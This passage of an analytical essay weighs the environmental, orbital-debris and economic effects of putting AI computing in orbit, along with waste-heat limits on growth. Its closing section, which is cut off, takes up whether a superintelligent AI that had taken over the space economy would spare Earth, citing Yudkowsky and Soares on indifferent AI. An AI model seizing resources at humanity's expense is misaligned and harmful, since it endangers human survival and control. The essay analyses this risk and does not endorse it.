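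The burden on Earth depends mostly on how much the satellites weigh. At Musk's target, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 10,000 tons and requires 67 Starship flights, while Forethought's slower scenario requires about 41,000 tons and 270 flights. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in a May letter that each satellite has a mass of 3,000 kilograms. If each handles the 120 to 150 kilowatts reported for AI1, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 20,000 to 25,000 tons, at least twice Musk's target.

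### The factories stay on the ground

Chips that run in orbit are still made in factories on Earth. Musk has noted that launching 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would first require factories on Earth to make 100 gigawatts of chips, according to SmallSat News (2026). Those factories use large amounts of electricity and purified water, and running the chips in orbit does not reduce that use.

The carbon footprint of the silicon itself is small. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 250 grams of CO₂ equivalent per square centimeter of chip. (CO₂ equivalent converts other pollutants into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) A Rubin processor has roughly 16 square centimeters of silicon, so its footprint would be four kilograms, or about 2,200 tons for the 560,000 processors that a gigawatt can power. This estimate leaves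 out memory, circuit boards and packaging, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the emissions from launch. It also excludes water and electricity use, which may matter more to a town near a chip factory.

Operators on the ground also replace their chips about every five years, so chip use is similar in both places. But an orbital operator has to discard the solar panels, radiators and frame along with the chips.

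Having to replace solar panels in orbit cancels most of the benefit of the stronger sunlight there. Forethought assumes silicon cells that lose 8% of their output each year, so a gigawatt needs about 5.9 square kilometers of cells at launch. Over 20 years, an operator would need four sets, or 23 square kilometers. An off-grid data center on the ground would need 17 to 23 square kilometers of equally efficient cells, and one set would last all 20 years.

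Orbital computing saves a lot of land. TechSpot reported that SpaceX is building an 11-million-square-foot factory, about one square kilometer, to produce roughly one gigawatt of orbital computing a year. If each satellite lasts five years, that factory could sustain five gigawatts. Forethought estimates that solar-powered data centers on the ground would need 50 to 100 square kilometers per gigawatt. It considers the water savings real but minor, because data centers would use a fairly small share of American water even if their capacity grew a hundredfold.

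### What the rockets burn

Ohs and colleagues put a Starship's propellant at 1,030 tons of liquid methane and 3,870 tons of liquid oxygen. The total of 4,900 tons is slightly more than Forethought's figure of 4,500 tons. Burning a kilogram of methane releases about 50 megajoules, so each flight uses about 14.3 gigawatt-hours of energy.

| For one gigawatt of satellites | 67 flights | 270 flights |
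|---|---|---|
| Methane | 69,000 tons | 278,000 tons |
| Energy in the methane | 960 gigawatt-hours | 3,900 gigawatt-hours |
| Time the satellites need to generate as much | 40 days | 160 days |
| Share of their output over five years | 2% | 9% |
| CO₂ from burning the methane | 190,000 tons | 760,000 tons |

The satellites would therefore take about six weeks to generate as much energy as their launch fuel contains if Musk's figure for their weight is right, and a little over five months if Forethought's is. A power plant would turn only about half of the methane's energy into electricity, so the satellites would match the plant's output in half that time. Separating and liquefying the oxygen also takes power, which might add 10% to 20%. Either way, fuel use isn't a serious objection to orbital computing.

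Pollution high in the atmosphere is a more serious problem. Most rockets emit black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Rain and wind remove soot near the ground within weeks, but soot from rockets can stay up for about three years, according to *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (Pultarova, 2026). Starship's methane burns more cleanly than the Falcon 9's kerosene. But Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, told Pultarova that Starship burns so much more fuel that the two rockets might produce similar amounts of soot per launch.

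Orbital computing would also require many more launches. The world made 324 orbital launches in 2025. If SpaceX operated a million three-ton satellites and replaced a fifth of them each year, it would need 4,000 fully loaded Starship launches a year. Pultarova cites an estimate of 15,300, which seems to assume heavier satellites. Atmospheric scientists who modeled 2,040 launches a year concluded that frequent launches could delay the recovery of the ozone layer, which protects people, crops and wildlife from ultraviolet light.

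Forecasts of this kind have so far been too low. Marais and colleagues predicted that large constellations' share of the space industry's climate impact would rise from 35% in 2020 to 42% in 2029. They later found that launches and fuel use had grown faster in 2023 and 2024 than they had assumed, according to Gizmodo's *The Satellite Industry Boom Is Driving an Untested Geoengineering Experiment, Scientists Warn*.

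### Satellites that burn up

SpaceX told the FCC that it will dispose of all satellites operating below 600 kilometers, about 200,000 of the million, by steering them into the atmosphere. For the rest, it wants to choose among re-entry, a higher disposal orbit and an orbit around the Sun.

SpaceX already burns up satellites routinely, including 260 Starlinks between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*. Even if each had weighed 800 kilograms, like the newer models, that would be about 420 tons a year at that rate.

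| | Tons re-entering per year | Compared with Starlink now |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink, at most | 420 | 1 |
| Only the 200,000 lowest computing satellites | 120,000 | 290 times |
| All million computing satellites | 600,000 | 1,400 times |

According to Pultarova's article, "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal will re-enter the atmosphere each year, but that estimate is far too low if SpaceX's satellites are as heavy as the company says.

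Re-entry pollutes the air in two ways. The shock wave ahead of a falling satellite heats the air until nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, which can destroy ozone. Ohs and colleagues use a figure of 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of falling hardware, which comes to 240,000 tons a year for a million satellites. The satellite's aluminum also burns to aluminum oxide, which can set off reactions that destroy ozone. If a third of each satellite is aluminum and all of it burns, the fleet would produce about 380,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. The one-third share is a guess, since satellite builders rarely disclose what their spacecraft contain. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminum oxide as the satellite constellations that companies were already planning.

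In 2023, researchers found metals from spacecraft in particles high in the atmosphere, and others have since detected lithium from a falling Falcon 9, according to Universe Monitor's *A new space race could turn our atmosphere into a ‘crematorium’*. Scientists don't yet know how much metal in the upper atmosphere would noticeably change ozone or climate.

Making satellites safer for people on the ground adds to the problem by leaving more of their material in the air. SpaceX designs its satellites to break up so completely that no piece lands with more than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from chest height.

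SpaceX has offered to deploy the satellites in phases, monitor the atmosphere and make adjustments. Its permit allows time for that, because the last deadline is in November 2040. But monitoring protects the atmosphere only if someone can stop the launches when the results are bad. SpaceX argues that the main American environmental review law doesn't apply to satellites in space, though it accepts that other agencies review launches under that law.

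Disposal orbits would spare the atmosphere but leave the hardware in space. SpaceX says in its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* that it would choose orbits from which a satellite takes more than 200 years to sink to 2,000 kilometers. If it sent the upper 800,000 satellites there, 2.4 million tons of dead hardware would accumulate every five years. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, warns that this could fill orbits that are now fairly empty. It also says there is no clear remedy for a satellite that fails on its way to an orbit around the Sun.

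### A brighter sky

The largest satellites would be visible even in daylight. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) considers a five-gigawatt station with a solar array four kilometers on a side, like the one Starcloud has proposed. From the ground it would look almost as wide as the Moon. Marcy calculates its brightness by scaling up from Starlink satellites, which have about 105 square meters of panel each. The station would have 140,000 times as much and would shine several times brighter than Venus, even with Starlink's dimming measures. Dozens of these stations would form a north-south line across the sky, visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise.

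A four-kilometer station moving at about 7.6 kilometers per second would block a star for about half a second as it passed, not for several seconds or even minutes, as Marcy says.

SpaceX's satellites would be much smaller but far more numerous. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) models the full constellation, using the 800 square meters per satellite that SpaceX gave the FCC. Under moderate light pollution, a person 30 degrees from the equator would see about 79,000 satellites at 6 p.m. in winter, compared with 470 stars. In the far north, part of the ring of satellites would be visible all night in winter.

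That model assumes that SpaceX does little to dim its satellites. SpaceX says it is aiming for magnitude 7, slightly too faint for the naked eye (higher magnitudes are fainter). With dimming like Starlink's, the rings would shrink to faint pinpricks, according to a simulation described in Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever*. But *Rings in the Sky* notes that today's satellites are still brighter than the International Astronomical Union recommends, and the planned ones would be much larger. The recommended limit is also stricter for higher orbits. At 1,002 kilometers, the top of SpaceX's permitted range, it works out to magnitude 7.65, which is fainter than SpaceX's goal.

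Dimming the satellites helps people who look at the sky with the naked eye more than it helps astronomers, whose telescopes can detect much fainter objects. The satellites would also radiate heat that interferes with infrared observations. Scientific American reports that some astronomers search for near-Earth asteroids at twilight, when satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are most visible. The FCC says that light pollution from satellites is mostly outside its authority.

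Moving a data center to orbit therefore spreads some of its burden from one town to everyone, including people who have never used AI.

### The risk of collisions

A collision between two satellites can produce thousands of fragments, each of which can destroy another satellite and create more. If fragments accumulate faster than the atmosphere removes them, the resulting cascade, called the Kessler syndrome, could make some orbits unusable for decades. This would also harm people on the ground, who depend on satellites for weather forecasting, navigation and communications.

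SpaceX says its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers in altitude, but safety depends much more on controlling the satellites than on how empty the space is. If a million satellites moved through that region at random, each with the 100 square meters that SpaceX gives for the body and radiator, and crossed paths at 10 kilometers per second, they would collide about 14,000 times a year. The actual number should be vastly lower because real satellites follow orderly orbits and steer to avoid collisions.

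SpaceX has controlled its Starlink satellites well. Forethought found no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of combined operation. Each satellite makes about 40 avoidance maneuvers a year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, or more than one every second, and the rate per satellite would probably rise as orbits filled up.

Satellites that lose control are the greater danger. SpaceX estimates that a dead satellite below 600 kilometers has a 0.03% to 0.07% chance of hitting a large object before it falls out of orbit, which is within the FCC's limit of 0.1%. But Boley and colleagues note that about 1% of Starlink satellites fail in orbit. At that rate, 2,000 of the lowest 200,000 computing satellites would fail in each five-year generation and together cause about one major collision. This assumes that orbits are no more crowded than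 in SpaceX's calculation. That calculation leaves out the solar panels because the company's tests suggest they break into negligible pieces.

The other 800,000 satellites would operate higher up, where the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. As of May, SpaceX had not given the FCC collision figures for those orbits, but it promised to do so before using them. Operators have a reason to go higher still, because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit avoids Earth's shadow all year only above about 1,400 kilometers.

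Samantha Lawler, a co-author of *Rings in the Sky*, told Mongabay that a million satellites would be "completely unsafe for collisions" (*Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers*, 2026). Forethought thinks traffic management and future methods of removing debris could probably control the risk. No one has managed even a tenth as many satellites, so there is not yet enough experience to tell who is right.

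### Carbon compared with a data center on the ground

Carbone 4's *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* reports the carbon analysis from ASCEND, a feasibility study funded by the European Commission and led by Thales Alenia Space. Getting the data center into orbit accounted for more than 70% of the footprint, and a large saving would require a rocket that emits a tenth as much over its lifetime per kilogram of cargo. In Orange's *Lower emissions and reinforced digital sovereignty*, the project's lead engineer says the first orbital data center could fly by 2050 if Europe builds such a rocket. The carbon analysis left out effects on the upper atmosphere and any extra computing that the new capacity might encourage.

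Ohs and colleagues at Saarland University compared computing in orbit with an off-grid solar data center on the ground. The current version of their paper finds that running a processor in orbit causes 1.6 times the emissions if it is launched on Starship and twice the emissions if launched on Falcon 9. Both figures are far below the tenfold difference that Scientific American reported when it described their work.

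Two assumptions in the calculation distort the result in opposite directions. The calculation adds the cost of launching batteries to every kilowatt-hour, although a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit uses batteries very little. It also assumes that a square meter of panel in orbit supplies 1,367 watts of electricity, the full power of the sunlight that reaches it, while real cells supply about 300 watts.

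*Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) applies the same model to a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that over five years the server would cause 15 tons of emissions on the ground and 108 tons, about seven times as much, in orbit if launched on Starship. But the paper's figure for launch emissions per kilogram is four times that in the current Saarland paper, apparently because it uses an earlier version of the model. The orbital total also counts the server's own launch twice, and counting it once lowers the total to 90 tons.

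*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing an orbital data center with one on the ground powered by natural gas. It says the ground data center would emit about ten times as much CO₂ over five years. Its own figures give a ratio between 60 and 120, but they count only rocket exhaust for the orbital data center and assume a very light satellite.

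The table compares the options for a one-gigawatt data center over five years, in which it uses 43.8 terawatt-hours. The figures use half a kilogram of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for gas and 34 grams for solar power with batteries, as in the Saarland paper. For orbit, they include launch, re-entry and making 5.9 square kilometers of solar cells. They leave out the smaller parts of the satellite, as well as chips, which data centers need both in orbit and on the ground.

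| One gigawatt for five years | Million tons of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ground, natural gas | 22 |
| Ground, solar with batteries | 1.5 |
| Orbit, 67 flights, Saarland launch figures | 1.1 |
| Orbit, 270 flights, Saarland launch figures | 2.1 |
| Orbit, 67 flights, Wilson's launch figure | 6 |
| Orbit, 270 flights, Wilson's launch figure | 22 |

The last two rows use an estimate from Andrew Wilson, a space sustainability researcher at Glasgow Caledonian University, who told Pultarova that each Starship launch causes about 76,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent. The Saarland figure is about 3,200 tons, including a share of the emissions from building the rocket. Even if SpaceX built a new rocket for every flight, the Saarland figure would rise only to 9,700 tons. Most of the gap probably comes from soot and other effects high in the atmosphere, which the Saarland model leaves out.

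If those effects are small, orbital computing causes 10 to 20 times less warming than a gas-powered data center, and about as much as one that runs on solar power and batteries. If Wilson is right and the satellites are heavy, orbital computing is no better than gas. Better measurements of Starship's soot would do more to settle the question than another life-cycle study. Even if the effects are small, a company that would otherwise build a solar-powered data center in the desert would do little for the climate by moving to orbit.

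### Building satellites from the Moon or asteroids

O'Neill planned to avoid most launches by building his colony mainly from lunar material. Computing satellites could partly do the same, because their solar cells, radiators and frames are mostly silicon and metal, and lunar soil contains plenty of silicon and aluminum. The chips would have to come from Earth for much longer, because making them takes an enormous network of specialized factories and suppliers.

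The server in the study by Sarwar and colleagues weighs 130 kilograms and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of servers would weigh about 13,000 tons. In Forethought's slower scenario, the other 28,000 tons could come from the Moon, and about 85 flights from Earth would be needed instead of 270. Lighter servers would require even fewer flights.

Building satellites from lunar aluminum would not make re-entry cleaner, because it burns to the same oxide as aluminum from Earth. To avoid this pollution, operators would have to recycle old satellites in space or keep them far from Earth. A request to a computer near the Moon would take at least 2.6 seconds to go there and back, which is slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a long job.

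Industry on this scale is a very long way off. Astronauts and probes have brought back less than 400 kilograms of Moon rock and about 130 grams of asteroid material, and nobody has made a solar panel or a metal beam on the Moon or an asteroid. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, but only in a laboratory on Earth.

Cheap rockets also weaken the case for lunar factories. Forethought expects orbital computing to become competitive when launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. At that price, a Starlink-style solar array would cost about $170 per kilogram to build on Earth and deliver to orbit. A lunar factory would have to supply arrays for less, including the cost of its machines, power and transport. Unless governments limit launches or charge for the pollution they cause, companies will probably keep building satellites on Earth for decades.

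## Whether expansion into space relieves competition or delays it

Orbital computing relieves power grids only as far as it displaces computing on Earth instead of adding to it.

### Scarce chips or scarce power

Whether computing in orbit replaces computing on Earth or adds to it depends mainly on whether companies are short of chips or power. Suppose factories can make 100 gigawatts' worth of chips a year and Earth has power for all of them. Sending 20 gigawatts of chips into orbit then reduces the load on Earth from 100 gigawatts to 80. But if Earth has power for only 80 gigawatts of chips, the other 20 could not have run there anyway, so the load on Earth is 80 gigawatts with or without the satellites.

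Forethought reports long waits for grid connections, which suggests that in 2026 companies are shorter of power than of chips, at least in the United States. If orbital computing existed at scale today, it would therefore mostly add to total computing capacity. But orbital computing at scale is unlikely before 2030, and by then chips could be scarcer than power.

Companies have the strongest reason to move computation into orbit when they can't get power on the ground, but that is also when moving does the least to ease the strain on towns.

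If computing in orbit became cheaper than computing on the ground, companies would stop building data centers on the ground, even where they could get power. The change would be slow because companies would keep using the buildings and grid connections they had already paid for.

### Rebound

Most real cases fall between full displacement and none. As long as orbital computing is a small part of the market, a standard result in economics gives the share:

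share displaced = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

When the price of computing falls by 1%, the supply response is the percentage by which companies cut capacity on the ground, and the demand response is the percentage by which customers use more. Long grid queues keep the supply response near zero because companies would fill any connection they could get, even at the lower price. A chip shortage keeps the demand response near zero because there aren't enough chips for customers to use more computing.

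Economists call it rebound when people use a technology more because it has become cheaper or more efficient. The International Energy Agency's figures for 2025 suggest that rebound in AI is large. Energy per task fell tenfold while electricity use rose 50%, so people must have run about 15 times as many tasks, if the tasks stayed similar. Treating the tenfold energy saving as a tenfold price cut gives a price elasticity of demand of about 1.2 in absolute value. That is probably too high, because AI also became more useful during the year, which would have raised demand even if the price had not changed.

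With a demand response of 1.2 and a supply response of 0.3, each gigawatt of computing launched into orbit would displace a fifth of a gigawatt on the ground. If the supply response rose to 1.2 as grid queues cleared, each would displace half a gigawatt. The supply figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how ground operators would respond to competition from orbit.

The effect on Earth also depends on where the extra computing runs. If computing is cheaper in orbit, most of the rebound will happen there, and its effects on Earth will come from more launches and chip factories. But cheap inference also makes a better model more valuable, which gives companies a reason to spend more on training, and training the largest models is the work most likely to stay on the ground.

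To be sure of relief, a government could limit how much power data centers draw. The limit would protect the grid whether or not anyone launched a satellite, but orbital computing would make it cheaper for companies to comply, and so perhaps make the limit easier to pass.

### The heat limit

Companies can often avoid shortages of power or land by building somewhere else on Earth, but this doesn't solve the problem of waste heat if the whole economy keeps growing, because the planet can shed heat only to space.

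Waste heat hardly affects the global climate today. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that human energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square meter, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, nearly 70 times as much.

Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 1,200 terawatts of extra heat would be 1% of that, or about 2.4 watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by asking how hot the surface must become to radiate the extra heat away:

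ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvins. Q is the added heat per square meter, and F is the absorbed sunlight, about 238 watts per square meter. With Q at 2.4 watts, the formula gives a warming of only 0.7°C.

The true figure is probably closer to 2°C, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimates imply that Earth warms by about 0.8°C for each extra watt per square meter once feedbacks like this have taken effect. Balbi and Lingam leave them out and describe their results as underestimates.

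| Warming from waste heat alone | Heat needed, with feedbacks | Heat needed, simple formula | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1,200 terawatts | 3,400 terawatts | 6 to 7 |
| 6°C | 3,800 terawatts | 10,400 terawatts | 8 to 9 |
| 12°C | 7,700 terawatts | 21,500 terawatts | 9 to 10 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse, and that 12°C could make large parts of Earth too hot for people. The two ways of calculating the heat differ by a factor of almost three, which is about one and a half doublings for an exponentially growing economy. The choice of calculation therefore changes the date of the limit much less than the growth rate does.

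These figures apply to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover.

Solar panels in a bright desert can add a lot of heat to Earth because they absorb sunlight that the sand would have reflected. Suppose sand reflects 35% of sunlight, and a panel with 25% efficiency reflects 10%. The panel needs four watts of sunlight to make one watt of electricity. The sand would have reflected 1.4 of those watts and the panel reflects 0.4, so Earth absorbs one extra watt for each watt of electricity. Over dark ocean, which reflects little sunlight, the panel would add almost no heat.

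Solar power also takes land. Covering all the world's land with 20% efficient panels would yield about 7,000 terawatts, according to the physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math. An economy that used 1,200 terawatts would need a sixth of that land, slightly more than North America.

Generating power in space and beaming it down would save that land, but the energy would still end up as heat on Earth. Avoiding that heat requires moving the machines that use the power into space too.

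### Why the limit might push industry off Earth

In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Carl Shulman makes a case for moving off Earth based on Earth's physical limits. He assumes that AI and robots can eventually do all human work. The number of workers then stops limiting growth, and machines build more machines until they run short of a physical resource. On Earth, he expects the shortage to be of metals, room for solar panels or the capacity to shed heat.

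Shulman estimates that Earth could sustain about a million watts per person. A human brain uses 20 watts, so that would run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much energy and room to shed heat. A society that rich could leave its oceans empty and move energy-hungry work into space, where he says there is "not much nature to disrupt." He singles out computing that produces information, since it doesn't have to be near its users.

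A million watts for each of eight billion people is 8,000 terawatts, nearly seven times the 1,200 terawatts that would cause about 2°C of warming. Generating that power with nuclear plants would warm Earth by about 12°C. Floating solar panels could avoid most of the warming, but they would cover the oceans that Shulman thinks people might want to protect. By his argument, then, industry would have a reason to leave Earth only after it had transformed much of the planet.

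Waste heat would also affect people sooner than machines. Chips can run with coolant at 40 to 60°C, so a data center could keep working on a planet 12°C warmer. A company that adds a thousandth of the heat suffers only a tiny part of the damage, so it has little reason to pay for a move. Governments would have to tax, cap or otherwise regulate waste heat before anyone moved computation into space because of it.

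A builder who wanted to stay on Earth could also cool the planet. Balbi and Lingam mention sunshades in space and reflective particles in the air. Offsetting 1,200 terawatts of heat would take a sunshade of at least 1.3 million square kilometers, which is enormous but far smaller than the solar array that an economy producing that much heat would need.

### How many doublings remain

Do the Math calculates how long energy use could keep growing at 2.3% a year, a rate chosen because it means a tenfold increase each century. American energy use has grown faster, by about 2.9% a year since 1650. The table compares the 2.3% rate with a rate of 0.48 a year, which comes from Damon Binder's estimate for an automated economy that runs on solar power. Compounded continuously, 0.48 means growth of 62% a year and a doubling every 17 months.

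| Growth in energy use | Doublings | At 2.3% a year | At Binder's 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 terawatts to the 1,200-terawatt heat limit | 6 | 180 years | 9 years |
| From there to all the sunlight that strikes Earth | 7 | 220 years | 10 years |
| From there to the Sun's whole output | 31 | 950 years | 45 years |

The solar system has about two billion times Earth's resources, but an exponentially growing economy would use them up in 31 doublings. At Binder's growth rate, moving into space would postpone a shortage by about 45 years.

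A Dyson swarm, a large group of collectors orbiting the Sun, would capture most of that output. Do the Math notes that a solid shell four millimeters thick, as far from the Sun as Earth is, would take as much material as Earth contains. Collectors can be much thinner. At 100 grams per square meter, collectors covering the same area would have about 40% of the Moon's mass, not counting engines or wiring.

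After that, growth would have to slow. The nearest other star is more than four light-years away, and the volume of space ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so that volume can't keep doubling every 17 months. If demand for energy kept growing, the economy could then compete for the last unused sunlight, including the half-billionth of the Sun's output that falls on Earth.

### How Binder gets these rates

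Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The supporting calculation, in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), starts from US government tables that record what 398 industries buy from one another and the buildings and equipment each uses.

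If an economy consumes nothing and reinvests everything, its output has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment needed. Binder finds the highest g at which every industry can supply what the others need, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate.

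The equation is easy to solve for a single industry. Suppose materials and wear use up 40 cents of every dollar of output, and each dollar of annual output requires $1.25 of equipment. The remaining 60 cents can buy new equipment, so the economy can grow by 0.60 ÷ 1.25, or 48% a year.

Binder assumes that robots and chips replace workers. A $30,000 robot that did $30 of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, and an eight-chip server might replace more than 100 workers. Labor then costs so little that the main limit on growth is how fast factories can make more factories. After allowing for harder mining and construction delays, Binder gets a doubling time of 1.2 years, or about 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

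Today's factories also contain much that only human workers need. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* redesigns production for an economy where labor is nearly free. With fossil fuels, the growth rate rises to 1.15 a year, a doubling every seven months, but carbon emissions are enormous. An economy that runs on electricity from today's solar panels grows at only 0.48 a year. Energy is the main bottleneck because the power industry needs about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, including the energy its suppliers use.

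Binder has also designed a solar power system meant to reproduce as quickly as possible. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI calls the design the only public example it knows of someone working out how quickly advanced AI could build a specific futuristic technology.

Today's solar panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder's panels would last one year, and each would be a thin plastic film, stapled to the ground, with two light-absorbing layers half a micrometer thick. Iron-air batteries would store power overnight.

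With power lines 1,000 kilometers long, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. With the factories and their construction time included, its capacity could double about every 16 days. At that pace, energy use would rise from 20 terawatts to the heat limit in about three months.

This is an upper limit for the power industry alone, and robots or chips could take longer to multiply. The design also relies on unproven parts. For example, its battery catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours.

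### Why growth might be slower

Binder's calculations assume full automation, which may not happen. RAND, an American research organization, modeled an economy with AI agents from 2025 to 2045 and estimated that they could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If that were added to today's rate of roughly 3% and energy use grew as fast as the economy, Earth would reach the heat limit in about 60 years. Binder replies that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything, which is a claim about technology. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

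One reader of Binder's first article thought chip production could become the bottleneck for growth, perhaps after a few doublings, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder doubted this but hadn't studied chips in detail. If the reader is right, growth would be slower, and chips in orbit would be more likely to displace chips on the ground.

Another reader asked who would buy all the output if people stayed in control, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A third reader answered that countries might use it for an arms race. Binder also thinks competition would discourage restraint. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one consumed half its output, that country would be less than half the size of the other after two years.

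Energy use might also stop rising as the economy grows. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a study from the University of Chicago, combines simple models of the economy and of waste heat. Depending on the assumptions, heat either never limits growth or does so within a few hundred years. Faster population growth can postpone the limit, because more people invent more ways to save energy. AI systems that did research might have the same effect, but they would use energy themselves.

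The study also uses historical data to argue that people can switch away from resources that become scarce. But using less energy per dollar of output lowers total energy use only if efficiency improves faster than output grows, and AI's rising electricity use shows how hard that can be.

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a civilization whose energy use is growing exponentially. It can keep growing on its planet until the heat destroys it, slow or stop its growth, or move its energy use into space. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time before the civilization reaches the heat limit. At 1% a year, humanity would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 410 years. But as long as energy use on the planet keeps growing at all, it will eventually reach the limit.

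### Whether Earth would come first

Moving into space helps people on Earth only if it happens before industry on Earth does serious damage. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilization could move in time. On present evidence, a fast-growing economy would probably use Earth's resources first.

Orbital industry would start far behind industry on Earth. Suppose it begins with one gigawatt while humanity uses 20 terawatts, and both grow exponentially at Binder's rate of 0.48 a year. Earth would reach the heat limit of 1,200 terawatts in about nine years, when orbit would have only 60 gigawatts. Orbit would take 29 years to reach 1,200 terawatts. To reach it in nine years, orbital industry would need a growth rate more than three times as high.

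Space industry would probably grow more slowly than industry on Earth at first. A solar panel on the ground can power the factory that makes the next panel. A panel in orbit can't do that until there are factories in space, and until then space industry would depend on mines, factories and launch sites on Earth. A larger economy on Earth could launch much more, but building it would also mean putting growth on Earth first.

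Moving only the computing wouldn't prevent the damage. Binder finds that the fastest-growing economy would consist largely of machinery, metal production and other heavy industry, so its factories would keep heating Earth even if its chips ran in orbit. It would also require a lot of mining. At 1,200 terawatts, even Binder's very thin solar power system would use more than a billion tons of copper, slightly more than all known reserves.

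The pace of growth could be dangerous. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots could at first double in number about once a year. As the technology improved, the doubling time might fall below a day before Earth ran out of room for robots. Forethought calls this a rough calculation, and it extrapolates from how quickly other industries have cut their costs. But even if doubling took a month, an economy at half the heat limit would reach twice the limit in two months, too soon for most governments to negotiate a treaty.

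Waste heat is easier to reverse than carbon dioxide emissions because it stops when the machines stop, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The oceans also warm slowly, so a few years above the limit would do less harm than a permanent breach. Mines and solar farms would be harder to undo than waste heat.

The difficulty of building a large industry in space is very uncertain. Epoch AI says that almost nobody has worked out what building a Dyson swarm would require, even if advanced AI did the work. If robots could build factories from lunar or asteroid material within a few years, industry in space might grow quickly enough to relieve competition before Earth filled up.

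A patient builder would lose fairly little by waiting for space. If it stopped at 100 terawatts on Earth instead of 1,200, it would give up at most about five years of growth at Binder's rate. But a rival that didn't stop would have an economy 12 times as large by then. Shulman doubts that countries would restrict growth severely for this reason, though he thinks they might agree to avoid the very fastest pace. He wants them to negotiate in advance both the limits and ways to verify them, because a country that already expects to win has less reason to agree.

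## Whether AI systems with the resources of space would leave Earth alone

A patient builder would lose little by holding back on Earth until it could expand in space, but it would need a reason to be patient. An AI system that had taken over the space economy might lack the reason that human satellite owners have, which is that they live on Earth.

Some people argue that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone even if it cared nothing for humans, because the solar system is so large that the AI would have no use for Earth. This claim is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as quickly as possible. If they are right, the resources of space would protect people even if alignment failed completely.

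### The comparison with Bernard Arnault

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the smallness of Earth's share of sunlight has almost no bearing on whether AI systems would leave Earth alone. Earth receives 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) points out that the same share of French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss of $77, but he won't give it to a stranger just because the amount is small to him.

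Wealth makes a gift affordable but gives the owner no reason to make it. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, and so could someone with far less money. Yudkowsky argues that the decision to spend depends almost entirely on what the owner wants.

An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need the resources of space to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI didn't want people to live, having a much larger supply of energy would give it no reason to leave them even a tiny share.

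The comparison assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky argues separately that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI care about them, and someone who doubts that can still accept the point about Arnault.

### Taking both Earth and space

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with access to the whole solar system wouldn't have to choose between Earth and the rest, so it would also use Earth if Earth yielded more energy than it took to collect.

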